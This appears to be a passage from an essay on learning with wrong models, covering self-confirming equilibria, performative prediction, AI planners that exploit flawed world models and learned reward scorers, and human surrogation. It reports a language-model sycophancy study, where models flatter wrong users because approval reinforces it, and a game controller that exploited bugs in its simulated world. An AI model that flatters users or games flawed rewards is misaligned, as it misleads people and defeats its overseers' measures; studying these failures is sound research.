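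Luck can decide which equilibrium an agent reaches. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. In one case the agent has two actions and two hypotheses, and each action produces data that favour the hypothesis under which that action is best. The agent eventually settles on one hypothesis and its matching action, and the paper calculates the probability of each outcome. Random draws do not prevent this, because the agent draws the losing hypothesis less and less often.

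### Overrating oneself and blaming the conditions

In the instructor's case a careful look at the records would reveal the error. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe a more stubborn case, in which an agent is certain of something false and uses his results to learn about something else. A simple version has

output = ability + condition − ½ × |action − condition|,

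plus random noise that averages zero. Let the agent be the head of a workshop. The condition is the quality of his staff, and the action is how much freedom he gives them, which should match their quality. His ability is 5 and the quality of the staff is 10, so the best he can do is to give them a freedom of 10 and produce 15.

He is wrongly certain that his ability is 6. He starts with the correct view of his staff, gives them a freedom of 10, and expects to produce 16. Average output is 15. Since he doesn't question his own ability, he blames the staff. A staff quality of 9.33 would explain the result, because 6 + 9.33 − 0.33 = 15. He then cuts their freedom to 9.33, which is too little, and output falls.

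| Freedom he gives | Average output | Staff quality that he infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 9.33 |
| 9.33 | 14.67 | 8.89 |
| 8.89 | 14.44 | 8.59 |
| 8.59 | 14.30 | 8.40 |
| … | … | … |
| 8 | 14 | 8 |

If he underrates the staff by d, he expects an output of 16 − d and gets 15 − d/2. These are equal when d is 2. He then expects 6 + 8 = 14 and gets 5 + 10 − 1 = 14, so he sees no reason to change his mind, even though he overrates himself by 1, underrates his staff by 2, and loses a unit of output.

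For simplicity, the table assumes that he waits for the noise to average out between changes and then judges by the latest results alone. Heidhues and colleagues proved that the beliefs of a Bayesian who uses all his data also converge to the point where expected and actual output agree, although their proof needs a smoother penalty than the one used here.

The damage arises because he can act on what he learns. If company rules had fixed the staff's freedom at 10, he would have underrated them by only 0.67 and output would have stayed at 15. The damage also grows with the penalty for choosing the wrong action, because each mistake then reduces output more and he has to think worse of his staff to explain the loss. If the penalty is 0.75 of the distance instead of half, he ends up underrating the staff by 4 and losing 3 units of output. At 0.9, he underrates them by 10 and loses 9 units.

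Underconfidence does far less harm. A head who thinks his ability is 4 expects output of 14, gets 15, and concludes that his staff are better than they are. He gives them too much freedom and output falls, but this time the fall partly corrects his error, because it makes the staff look less good. His estimate of their quality settles at 10.67, and he loses a third of a unit of output. Heidhues and colleagues proved that, however steep the penalty, an underconfident agent loses less than the amount by which he underrates himself.

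Overconfidence does no lasting harm when the best action depends only on the total of ability and condition. If the head were choosing how many orders to accept, and only the workshop's combined ability mattered, he would still overrate himself and underrate his staff. But because he can't tell his own contribution from theirs, the two errors would cancel, and he would accept the right number.

Heidhues and colleagues find parallels in studies of management, where a boss tightens control over a disappointing subordinate, who then loses motivation and disappoints the boss further. They call this evidence casual, but a laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, reports support for their theory.

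### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year, and worried readers then withdraw their money, so that the real chance is 30 per cent plus half the published figure. If the newspaper prints 30 per cent, the real chance is 45 per cent. If it then prints 45 per cent, the real chance is 52.5 per cent. If it keeps correcting itself, its forecast approaches 60 per cent, the figure at which the forecast is exactly right, although the risk would have been 30 per cent if the newspaper had printed nothing.

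*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced a general theory of such forecasts. Let θ be the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) the data that the world produces once people use the model with those settings, and Risk(θ′, D(θ)) the average loss of settings θ′ on those data. The settings θ are stable if no other θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)). They are optimal if they minimise Risk(θ, D(θ)), which accounts for how the data change with θ. Retraining means repeatedly fitting the model to the data produced by its last use. If retraining converges, it converges to a stable point.

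A stable point can be a bad outcome. Suppose a bus company runs four buses an hour. Frequent service attracts passengers, so each bus earns 0.75 times the number of buses per hour, which is 3. Running n buses costs n²/2, so the company's profit is 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Its planner treats earnings of 3 per bus as fixed and calculates that three buses would make 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5. But when the company cuts the service to three, earnings drop to 2.25 per bus and profit to 2.25. The planner updates the figure and recommends a further cut. As this repeats, the service shrinks towards zero, where the forecast of no demand is correct and the company makes no profit, its worst possible result.

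How strongly the world responds determines whether retraining settles and whether the end point is good. In the bus example, retraining settles if each extra bus on the timetable raises earnings per bus by less than 1. The end point is the best possible if the rise is below ½ and the worst possible if it is between ½ and 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition for convergence, which is that the data must not be too sensitive to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that even when this condition holds, the only stable point can be the one with the greatest loss. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable points are nearly optimal in some cases, but a planner who only retrains can't tell whether his is one of them.

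Retraining does produce evidence of the error before it settles, though. The planner predicted a profit of 4.5 and got 2.25, and each later cut also earned less than predicted. Someone who asked why the predictions kept coming out too high could have noticed that the model lacked the link between timetable and demand.

### What it takes to expose the error

One reliable fact from outside can be enough to correct a wrong model. If the head of the workshop learned from an independent appraisal that his ability is 5, he could work out from his existing results that the quality of his staff is 10.

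Whether an experiment exposes the error can depend on its direction. At a freedom of 8, the head believes that giving his staff a freedom of 9 would lower output to 13.5, but it would actually raise output to 14.5. If he tried 7 instead, output would be 13.5, as he expected, so an experiment in the direction he already favours would only seem to confirm his model. With a smoothly curved penalty, a change in either direction would reveal a discrepancy, though a small change might reveal only a tiny one. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of government limit this kind of error, because each party tries policies that the other would not.

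Even the right experiment doesn't correct a belief that the agent refuses to doubt. Suppose the head has to alternate between a freedom of 8 and one of 9, and remains certain that his ability is 6. By Berk's theorem, he comes to believe that staff quality is 8.6, the best compromise between the results. He then predicts outputs of 14.3 and 14.4, and gets 14 and 14.5. This is an improvement, but he has no hypothesis that fits both results. To go further, he needs a test that can reject the whole model, including his opinion of himself. Heidhues and colleagues show that his beliefs pass one quite demanding test, which compares the noise he infers from his results with the noise he expects. As long as he settles on a single action, the two match perfectly in the long run.

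Ba studied an agent that allows for its model being wrong. It uses one model but switches to a rival if the results so far are sufficiently more probable under the rival. Ba proved that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one, as long as it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent may reach and never leave. At a freedom of 8, the head's model and the true one both predict 14, so no amount of further data favours either. At 9, their predictions differ by one unit. If the weekly noise has a standard deviation of 1 and he keeps his estimate of the staff at 8, about six weeks at 9 would be enough to give the true model odds of 20 to 1.

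An open mind helps, because a wrong model survives every rival only if the agent starts out nearly convinced of the equilibrium belief. But if the agent considers too many rivals, one may fit the noise by luck, as in the optimizer's curse, and displace even a true model. Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence to survive comparison with rival models, because the beliefs it produces reinforce themselves.

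Distrusting one's own model gives only limited protection against error. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani 2025) considers an agent that fears that none of its models is correct and hedges against this, but worries less when one of them has explained past observations well. The head would therefore worry less as he approached his false belief, because it would explain his results better and better. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti 2026), a master's thesis on games between players who distrust their own models, finds that more informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes that can sustain themselves, but greater caution does not reliably do so.

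Competition may not remove wrong models either. Ba cites work by Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober on games in which a false belief benefits the person who holds it. A seller who overrates his water may hold out for a better price than a realistic seller would get. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) also examines when mistaken learners can persist in a population.

### Artificial agents that check their predictions

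Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a generalisation of Berk–Nash equilibrium to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, an agent that cannot tell approval from accuracy flatters its users, and the approval it receives supports the belief that flattery was right. They conclude from experiments on six families of language models that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and does not rise smoothly with the size of the reward. Behaviour alone may not be enough to support that conclusion, because their theorem about long-run behaviour assumes a Bayesian learner, and a language model may show the predicted pattern for other reasons.

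Other researchers have built agents that look for faults in their own models. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) describes a framework in which one component chooses actions and another writes a world model as a computer program. After each step, the framework compares the action's predicted result with the actual one and requests a revision if observed results contradict the program. But the first component skips actions that the program predicts will fail. If such a prediction is wrong, the framework has no result to compare it with, like the farmer who never plants the new crop. The error can persist until some other contradiction leads to a revision that happens to fix it.

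The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) deliberately experiments where its model cannot explain what it sees. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game it planned to fill three cups, filled them as predicted, and received no reward. It concluded that filling the cups was not the way to win, so it corrected a belief about its goal even though its prediction about the cups had been right. The paper presents this as one of several selected examples, which show that the method can work but not how often.

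*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents tend to use a simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess is wrong, the simulator may entrench the error by producing a plausible scene that agrees with it. The paper recommends simulating several hypotheses and keeping the one whose predictions best match the observation. This works only if the hypotheses predict different observations. The head of the workshop could simulate "my ability is 6 and the staff are 8" and "my ability is 5 and the staff are 10", but at a freedom of 8 both would predict an output of 14.

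## Experiments with artificial planners

Researchers who build an artificial planner usually build its world as well, so they can do experiments that nobody can do with a central bank. They can run the same plan in the planner's model and in the simulator that serves as its real world. They can also replace the model or the reward function with a perfect one to find out which caused a failure.

### A game learned from recordings

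In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside its own imitation of a video game. The original game is a level of Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the level.

Two neural networks learned from recordings of 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. One compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. The other used the current list and the player's move to predict the next list and whether the player would die. Together the networks formed a playable copy of the game. A small controller then practised only in the copy, while an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly adjusted it towards the versions that survived longest.

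In early trials, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, it could make the fireball vanish by moving in certain ways. These tricks depended on errors in the copy of the game, which could not even track the number of monsters. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

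To remedy this, they made the copy less predictable. The network gives probabilities for several possible next pictures, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the copy picks among them. The table shows the average survival of controllers that practised at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the copy | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
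| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, so training at the two lowest settings gave no benefit. At the 0.10 setting, this was because the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the agent did, and not because the agent had found a clever trick. Almost any policy got a nearly perfect score, so training did not reward the controller for learning to dodge.

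At a randomness setting of 1.15, the copy was harder than the real game, where the controller scored higher. With still more randomness, its score in the real game fell. Scores in the copy were highest at 0.10, so it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 was best.

The same kind of model caused no such problem in a car-racing game, where the controller trained on the real track and used the network's internal state only as extra information. The controller scored 906 points with this information and 632 with the compressed picture alone. Its reward came from the real track, so it could not increase that reward by exploiting the model's errors.

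### Harder search with a learned scorer

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens to simulated robots when their planners search harder. Each planner started from a copied policy, which a network had learned by imitating recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner made 256 noisy variations on what the copied policy would do over the next 20 steps. A scorer rated the predicted results, and the planner averaged the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It then carried out the first action of the averaged plan and began again.

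The scorer was a neural network trained on choices between pairs of short recordings. Some choices came from people and others from a program that imitated a slightly unreliable person. A plan's weight was proportional to e^(score/λ), so a smaller λ meant a harder search. A plan that scored one point more than another got 1.4 times the other's weight at the gentle setting of λ = 3, and practically all of their combined weight at the hard setting of λ = 0.01.

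The planner predicted movements with the true simulator, so its model was perfect and the experiment mainly tests the effects of a wrong reward function. Wrong models can lead to the same bad choices. The table shows the true reward the robots collected, averaged over 10 or 20 runs. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Hopper has one leg, and the other tasks use a robot arm.

| Task and source of labels | Copied policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
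|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

In every row, searching harder with the learned scorer reduced the true reward. On HalfCheetah, searching harder with a perfect scorer raised the true reward from 884 to 980, so errors in the learned scorer caused the loss there.

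Hopper is different because even the perfect scorer did worse, dropping from 575 to 396. Under hard search the robot usually fell over before the run ended, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead cannot predict such a fall. The perfect scorer finished 106 points below the copied policy and the learned scorer 146 points below, so most of the learned scorer's shortfall would have occurred even with a correct reward function and a correct model.

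The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but hard search with a scorer trained on human choices failed in all 20. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Yet the human choices were excellent training labels by the usual standard. One of the two researchers had judged 300 pairs of recordings without knowing which was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs where they made a choice.

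The problem came from the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random, but it never opened the drawer when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and put the rest in the true order. The scorer needed examples of small differences, presumably because the planner mostly chooses among slight variations on a single plan.

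Standard tests did not reveal this. Developers usually check a scorer on pairs they kept out of its training. On such pairs, the drawer scorer trained on 500 labels from the program was right 88 per cent of the time, but on the planner's own 256 plans its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards. The Hopper scorer showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on the recorded data and 0.66 on the planner's plans. A scorer that does well on typical behaviour may therefore be useless for comparing the plans a planner considers.

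The losses seemed to arise in two ways. On the drawer task with the program's labels, the scorer's rating of what the robot did rose while the true reward fell, as if the planner had found situations that the scorer overrated. On the plate task, and with human labels, the rating fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse recurring at every step, because the planner kept choosing plans that looked good only until it planned again. They offer both explanations as interpretations of the data and don't claim to have proven either.

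Harder search does not always lower the true reward. When the arm had to open a window, hard search with a learned scorer raised the true reward from 295 to at least 375. When the scorer was trained on 2,000 labels instead of 500, harder search also no longer lowered the reward on the drawer task, but on the plate task it still cut the reward from 977 to 319.

In a further test, the planner predicted movements with a learned model instead of the true simulator. With a perfect scorer and hard search, it collected 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. Errors in the learned model reduced the planner's gain over the copied policy by about half on HalfCheetah and about 40 per cent on the drawer, but the planner still did better than the copied policy. The learned scorer hurt performance more, since hard search with it did worse than the copied policy on both tasks.

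### Which prediction errors matter

A planner may never use much of what its model predicts. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world to test how much this affects the value of accuracy. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state of the world. Six of them matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which don't affect the task, describe a colour, a blinking light and two wandering objects.

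The planner tries every sequence of four moves in its model, takes the first move of the best sequence, looks at the true state and plans again. Wang and colleagues took the true rules and added random errors to the predictions. They combined eight levels of error in the relevant numbers with six levels in the irrelevant ones, which made 48 models, and they trained seven more on data. They measured each model's error over ten steps as the average of

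Σ wⱼ (predicted value of number j − its true value)².

This is the total error if all twelve weights wⱼ are equal, and the decision-relevant error if only the six relevant numbers have nonzero weight.

Across the 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the planner's success, where −1 would mean that the planner always did better with a more accurate model. The correlation for decision-relevant error was −0.84. Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the first model's extra error was all in the irrelevant numbers, while most of the second's was in the relevant ones. The planner succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the first and 37 per cent with the second.

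Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm either, because the planner rounds positions to whole squares. Errors of 0.10 of a square per step left success at 97 per cent. Success fell to 85 per cent at 0.20, 46 per cent at 0.30 and 37 per cent at 0.35. Independent errors add up, so the typical total error after four steps is twice that of a single step. By then, an error of 0.10 per step puts a coordinate in the wrong square about 1 per cent of the time, compared with nearly half the time for an error of 0.35.

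Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a deadly trap. A model that often got the colour wrong had been harmless in the first game, but in this one the agent using it succeeded only 82 per cent of the time. With a model that got the blinking light wrong, the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time, even though that model's total error was slightly larger.

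The correlation of −0.84 is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes mostly from the 48 models with added errors, and Wang and colleagues designed the planner to ignore the six irrelevant numbers, so errors in those numbers could not make its plans worse. Among the seven learned models, both kinds of error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so the less accurate models tended to plan better. Seven models are too few to establish this pattern, but their results don't support either measure of error as a predictor of success.

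The learned models also had flaws that their overall error did not reveal. One model was trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its total error was no larger than that of models with which the planner succeeded 97 per cent of the time, but it predicted that an agent standing on the key would still not have it. With this model, every plan that led through the door appeared to fail, so the agent wandered on the near side of the wall until time ran out and never reached the goal.

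Another learned model was trained only on the six relevant numbers. It had the smallest decision-relevant error of the seven, but planning with it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time because its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate from data which numbers were relevant, but about 40 per cent of the estimated weight fell on irrelevant ones. Their measure is therefore useful mainly to someone who already knows what the task depends on.

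### Accurate for one step, wrong for many

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, which reproduces the earlier system LeWorldModel, reports figures for a similar puzzle. A dot moves through two rooms connected by one door. The model predicts how a compressed form of the picture will change, and the planner looks for actions that should bring the predicted picture close to a picture of the goal. The study compared three trained versions of the model. In the table, an error of 1 would mean that the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves. A near goal is 25 frames ahead in a recording, and a far goal is 100 frames ahead.

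| One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps | Average final distance from a far goal, after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random moves | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

Models with better one-step predictions got better results for near goals but not for far ones. With the two more accurate models, the dot tended to overshoot a far goal and finished farther from it than if it had moved at random. It may have overshot because a more accurate model leads the planner to choose the largest possible movements, but the study did not test this.

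The result covers one simple task, three versions of the model, a single training run for each and 50 trials per figure. The two versions that overshot also used the last three frames to make a prediction, while the third used only one, so accuracy may not be the cause of the overshooting. The study shows that one-step accuracy can mislead someone choosing a model for long plans, but not how often this happens.

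### Street maps inside sequence predictors

The planners described so far each had a separate model of the world. Some neural networks have no such part but may still learn a model while training to predict sequences. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi journeys through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Some learned from shortest routes and others from random ones.

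The transformers gave valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 per cent of cases. But legal turns are weak evidence that a transformer has learned a map of the city. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the game Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

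A stricter test checks whether a transformer allows exactly the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the transformer trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The map implied by the second transformer's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A true map with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much closer to Manhattan.

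Vafa and colleagues used detours to show how a wrong model of the world harms navigation. They replaced some of each transformer's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, and counted how many journeys remained valid.

| Share of turns replaced | Valid journeys after training on shortest routes | Valid journeys after training on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
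| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

A transformer trained only on efficient journeys gets little training in recovering from a wrong turn. The same team found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as someone interfered with its moves, while one trained on artificial games did not.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the transformer trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. A simple probe also found the correct next intersection for 89 per cent of legal moves. The network also used this information. When they altered its activity to represent a different intersection next to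 the goal, it chose the right move from there in 93 per cent of test cases, compared with none without the alteration.

This transformer had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and the signal for the true position weakens on long journeys. Noise can then make the pattern for another intersection the strongest, so the transformer can choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Many of these position errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

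The slips were worst when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations made up 5.4 per cent of those in the test but only 0.1 per cent of those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so either the repair was incomplete or the detours caused other problems as well.

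The earlier conclusion still holds for the transformers trained on shortest routes, with or without small variations, where the same method could reliably identify no more than 17 per cent of intersections. A model can make the same wrong turn because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position. These faults need different repairs, and someone who sees only the journeys cannot tell which repair is needed.

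### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A common defence against exploitation is to train several models or scorers on the same data, starting from different random settings, and to distrust plans on which they disagree. Suppose five scorers all give plan A 10 points but give plan B 20, 18, 12, 6 and 4. Plan B has the higher average, 12. A cautious planner subtracts the standard deviation of each plan's scores from their average, which leaves plan A with 10 and plan B with 5.7, so it chooses plan A.

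In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, this penalty raised the reward on the drawer task from 504 to 801 with the program's labels, and the drawer opened in every run. The penalty helped little on HalfCheetah and Hopper and did not help on the plate task. With human labels, the drawer opened in one run out of ten.

The method can detect only errors on which the scorers differ. If all five overrate a bad plan by the same amount, the penalty is zero. Scorers that learn from the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Ha and Schmidhuber also thought that uncertainty estimates only partly help when the model predicts how the world will change.

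### Limits on search

Another defence is to stop the planner from relying too heavily on its favourite plans. Bakshi and Bose worked out how much reliance is safe. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the plans, and let s measure how unevenly the planner weights them. If it divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). They proved that

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s,

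where both gains compare the weighted choice with a plan drawn at random. No tighter limit is possible without knowing more about the errors.

Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best plan scores about 2.8 above the average. If the planner puts all its weight on that plan, s is about 16, and the true gain could be as low as 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. If it divides its weight among the best 64 plans, the predicted gain falls to about 1.27, but s falls to 1.73, so the true gain is at least 1.27 − 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.40. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search.

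Using this limit requires a value for σ. Bakshi and Bose estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by their true reward and checking how often the scorer's ranking matched. The resulting planner opened the drawer and slid the plate in every run, while keeping 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's reward. With human labels, the estimate implied that the scorer was no help, so the planner stopped searching.

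This was the safest remedy in the comparison, but its benefit was modest. In four of the five rows of the earlier table, the robot would have done better to follow the copied policy without planning. The limited search beat the copied policy only on Hopper, by 539 to 502. A robot in use would also need a person to rank the 100 pairs, since it cannot look up their true reward. When the person who had labelled the drawer recordings ranked the pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer every time.

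### Shorter plans

Shorter plans give errors less time to accumulate, which is the reasoning behind the safe horizon. Wang and colleagues had their planner look one, two or four moves ahead. Errors in the relevant numbers did more harm the further it looked, while errors in the irrelevant numbers did no harm at any depth.

Unlike most planners, theirs consulted a table of the exact value of every state at the end of each short plan, so it lost nothing by looking only one move ahead. Without such a table, a short plan can fail. The Hopper planner ignored everything beyond 20 steps, and the robot fell. A practical planner has to estimate what happens after its plan ends, and that estimate can be as wrong as the model. Shorter plans also don't fix a bad scorer. When Bakshi and Bose tried other planning lengths, hard search still did worse.

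### Fresh data from the planner's own behaviour

A planner tends to exploit its model or scorer where training data are lacking, so an obvious remedy is to gather data there. Bakshi and Bose tested this on the drawer with a budget of 500 labels. They trained a scorer on 250 pairs of old recordings, let the planner search with it, and used the other 250 labels on what the planner did. Hard search then collected 834 instead of 504. With the penalty for disagreement as well, it opened the drawer every time and collected 975, more than the copied policy's 898. The penalty and the fresh labels probably help each other, because the penalty discourages plans that the data do not cover and the labels extend that coverage.

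Training on more relevant experience is the most promising remedy, though the evidence for it comes from one task. The agent that never expected to get the key needed examples of picking it up, and a penalty on uncertain plans would have made it even less likely to try. When Wang and colleagues trained on 20,000 moves, 40 per cent of them from an expert, success rose to 75 per cent, although they also used a larger network. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder games to need repeated rounds of acting and retraining, because a random player never reaches most parts of such games.

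Collecting new data outside a simulator can do harm, because the planner has to act on its flawed plans before anybody can learn from them. A robot arm can miss a handle many times with little harm, but a reservoir manager can't run the farms dry to find the errors in his table. The new labels also need to be correct. If a person can't see the small differences that matter, collecting more of their judgements may repeat the old error.

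### What small worlds leave out

Results from a small world may not carry over to another version of the same model. The study of the two-room arena tested whether the planner has more trouble with goals behind the wall. Its author chose 110 pairs of goals at matching distances and fixed the design before seeing any results. The planner reached 79 per cent of goals in the same room and 40 per cent of those in the other. After a correction to how the planner described its actions to the model, the gap shrank from 39 points to 13. With another trained version of the model, the gap was −6 points, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the experiments above have not been checked in this way.

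A simulated world can also differ from the world it is meant to copy in ways that people overlook. For three training runs, the same author tested planning in a simplified copy of the arena that looked almost identical to the original. The planner did worse than random there because of the drawing style. In the network's representation, the simplified pictures were about 25 times as far from the training pictures as the training pictures were from each other.

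Researchers also choose which errors to put into these worlds, so the experiments can show that an error can ruin a plan, but not how common such errors are elsewhere. Bakshi and Bose used small networks as scorers, and Wang and colleagues described their world with twelve numbers. Larger systems might learn better models, or search well enough to find rarer errors, and these experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

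These experiments cannot test the Lucas critique, because the rules of their worlds stay fixed and nobody in them changes behaviour in response to the planner's policy. The planners also have no reason to prefer a comforting belief to a true one.

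## Experiments with people

Unlike the planners in the last section, people can have reasons to prefer one belief to another. A belief may flatter them, help them win an argument, or justify what their employer pays for. In a laboratory, researchers can give half of the participants such a reason and then compare what the two groups believe.

### Taking the measure for the goal

The reservoir staff who took readings on windy afternoons knew that wind adds no water, but people in their position can forget that raising a measure may not advance the goal behind it. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term surrogation for managers' tendency to act as though a performance measure were the strategic goal itself. For example, a manager whose company wants satisfied customers may start to treat the score on a satisfaction survey as satisfaction.

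Choi and colleagues explain surrogation by attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Surrogation happens when the goal is hard to grasp, the measure is available, and the person doesn't consciously reject substituting the measure for the goal. They expected pay to encourage surrogation, and in two experiments it was more common among managers paid on a single measure of a strategy than among those paid on several.

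A manager who pursues a survey score for money may still understand what it means. One way to test this is to stop the payments. If the reservoir company cancelled its bonus, staff who had only wanted the money would stop waiting for wind, but those who had come to think of the reading as the water would carry on. Choi and colleagues found that surrogation persisted when they removed the incentive, and also when they changed it so that pursuing the measure cost participants money.

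A badly chosen reward can therefore leave people with a wrong model, and a later experiment by Jeremiah Bentley suggests how. Paying participants based on one measure led them to distort their decisions, which in turn changed their beliefs about how much the measure drove the result. The effect was larger in people with a strong preference for consistency, so participants may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they were already doing. When Bentley let participants explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and surrogated less, meaning they were less inclined to treat the measure as the goal it stood for.

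Pay is not essential to surrogation, though. Paul Black and colleagues found that people surrogated on a measure simply because they had received it, even after learning that it counted no more towards their pay than other measures did.

In a follow-up study of another remedy, Choi and colleagues found that managers who helped select the strategy surrogated less. Taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice did not have the same effect. Using several measures also helps, perhaps because it is harder to mistake any one of them for the goal, but the measures can still share a fault, just as three gauges along the same windy shore would all read too high.

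Surrogation is sometimes deliberate. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 managers and found that executives designed displays of performance figures so that the managers below them would treat the figures as the strategy. The managers thought this improved results, though that is only their impression. This shortcut could work well for a narrow job with a good measure, just as a fixed rule can serve an agent whose task never changes.

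### Confidence before an interview

Motivated beliefs are easiest to study when the truth is known and the motive is money. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 participants ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. Each participant belonged to an anonymous group of four. Half of the participants then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

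All the participants then privately stated the chance that they had scored in the top two of their group. To reward accuracy, the researchers then had a computer draw another probability at random for each participant. If the computer's figure was higher than the participant's, the participant got a lottery ticket with that chance of winning €3. Otherwise, the participant won €3 if they were in the top two. People have the best chance of winning under these rules when they state what they believe.

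Participants who expected to persuade somebody put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0 per cent on average, compared with 57.8 per cent in the control group. Only half of the participants could be in the top two, so both groups were overconfident, by about 12 and 8 percentage points.

This difference of 4.2 points is weak evidence on its own. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and rises above it if one very pessimistic member of the control group is excluded. But Schwardmann and van der Weele ran a second experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent against 54.4, with a p-value of 0.006. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When these participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in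 ways that tended to bring good news. The reservoir manager who puts off a survey because he dreads a shortage protects his belief in a similar way.

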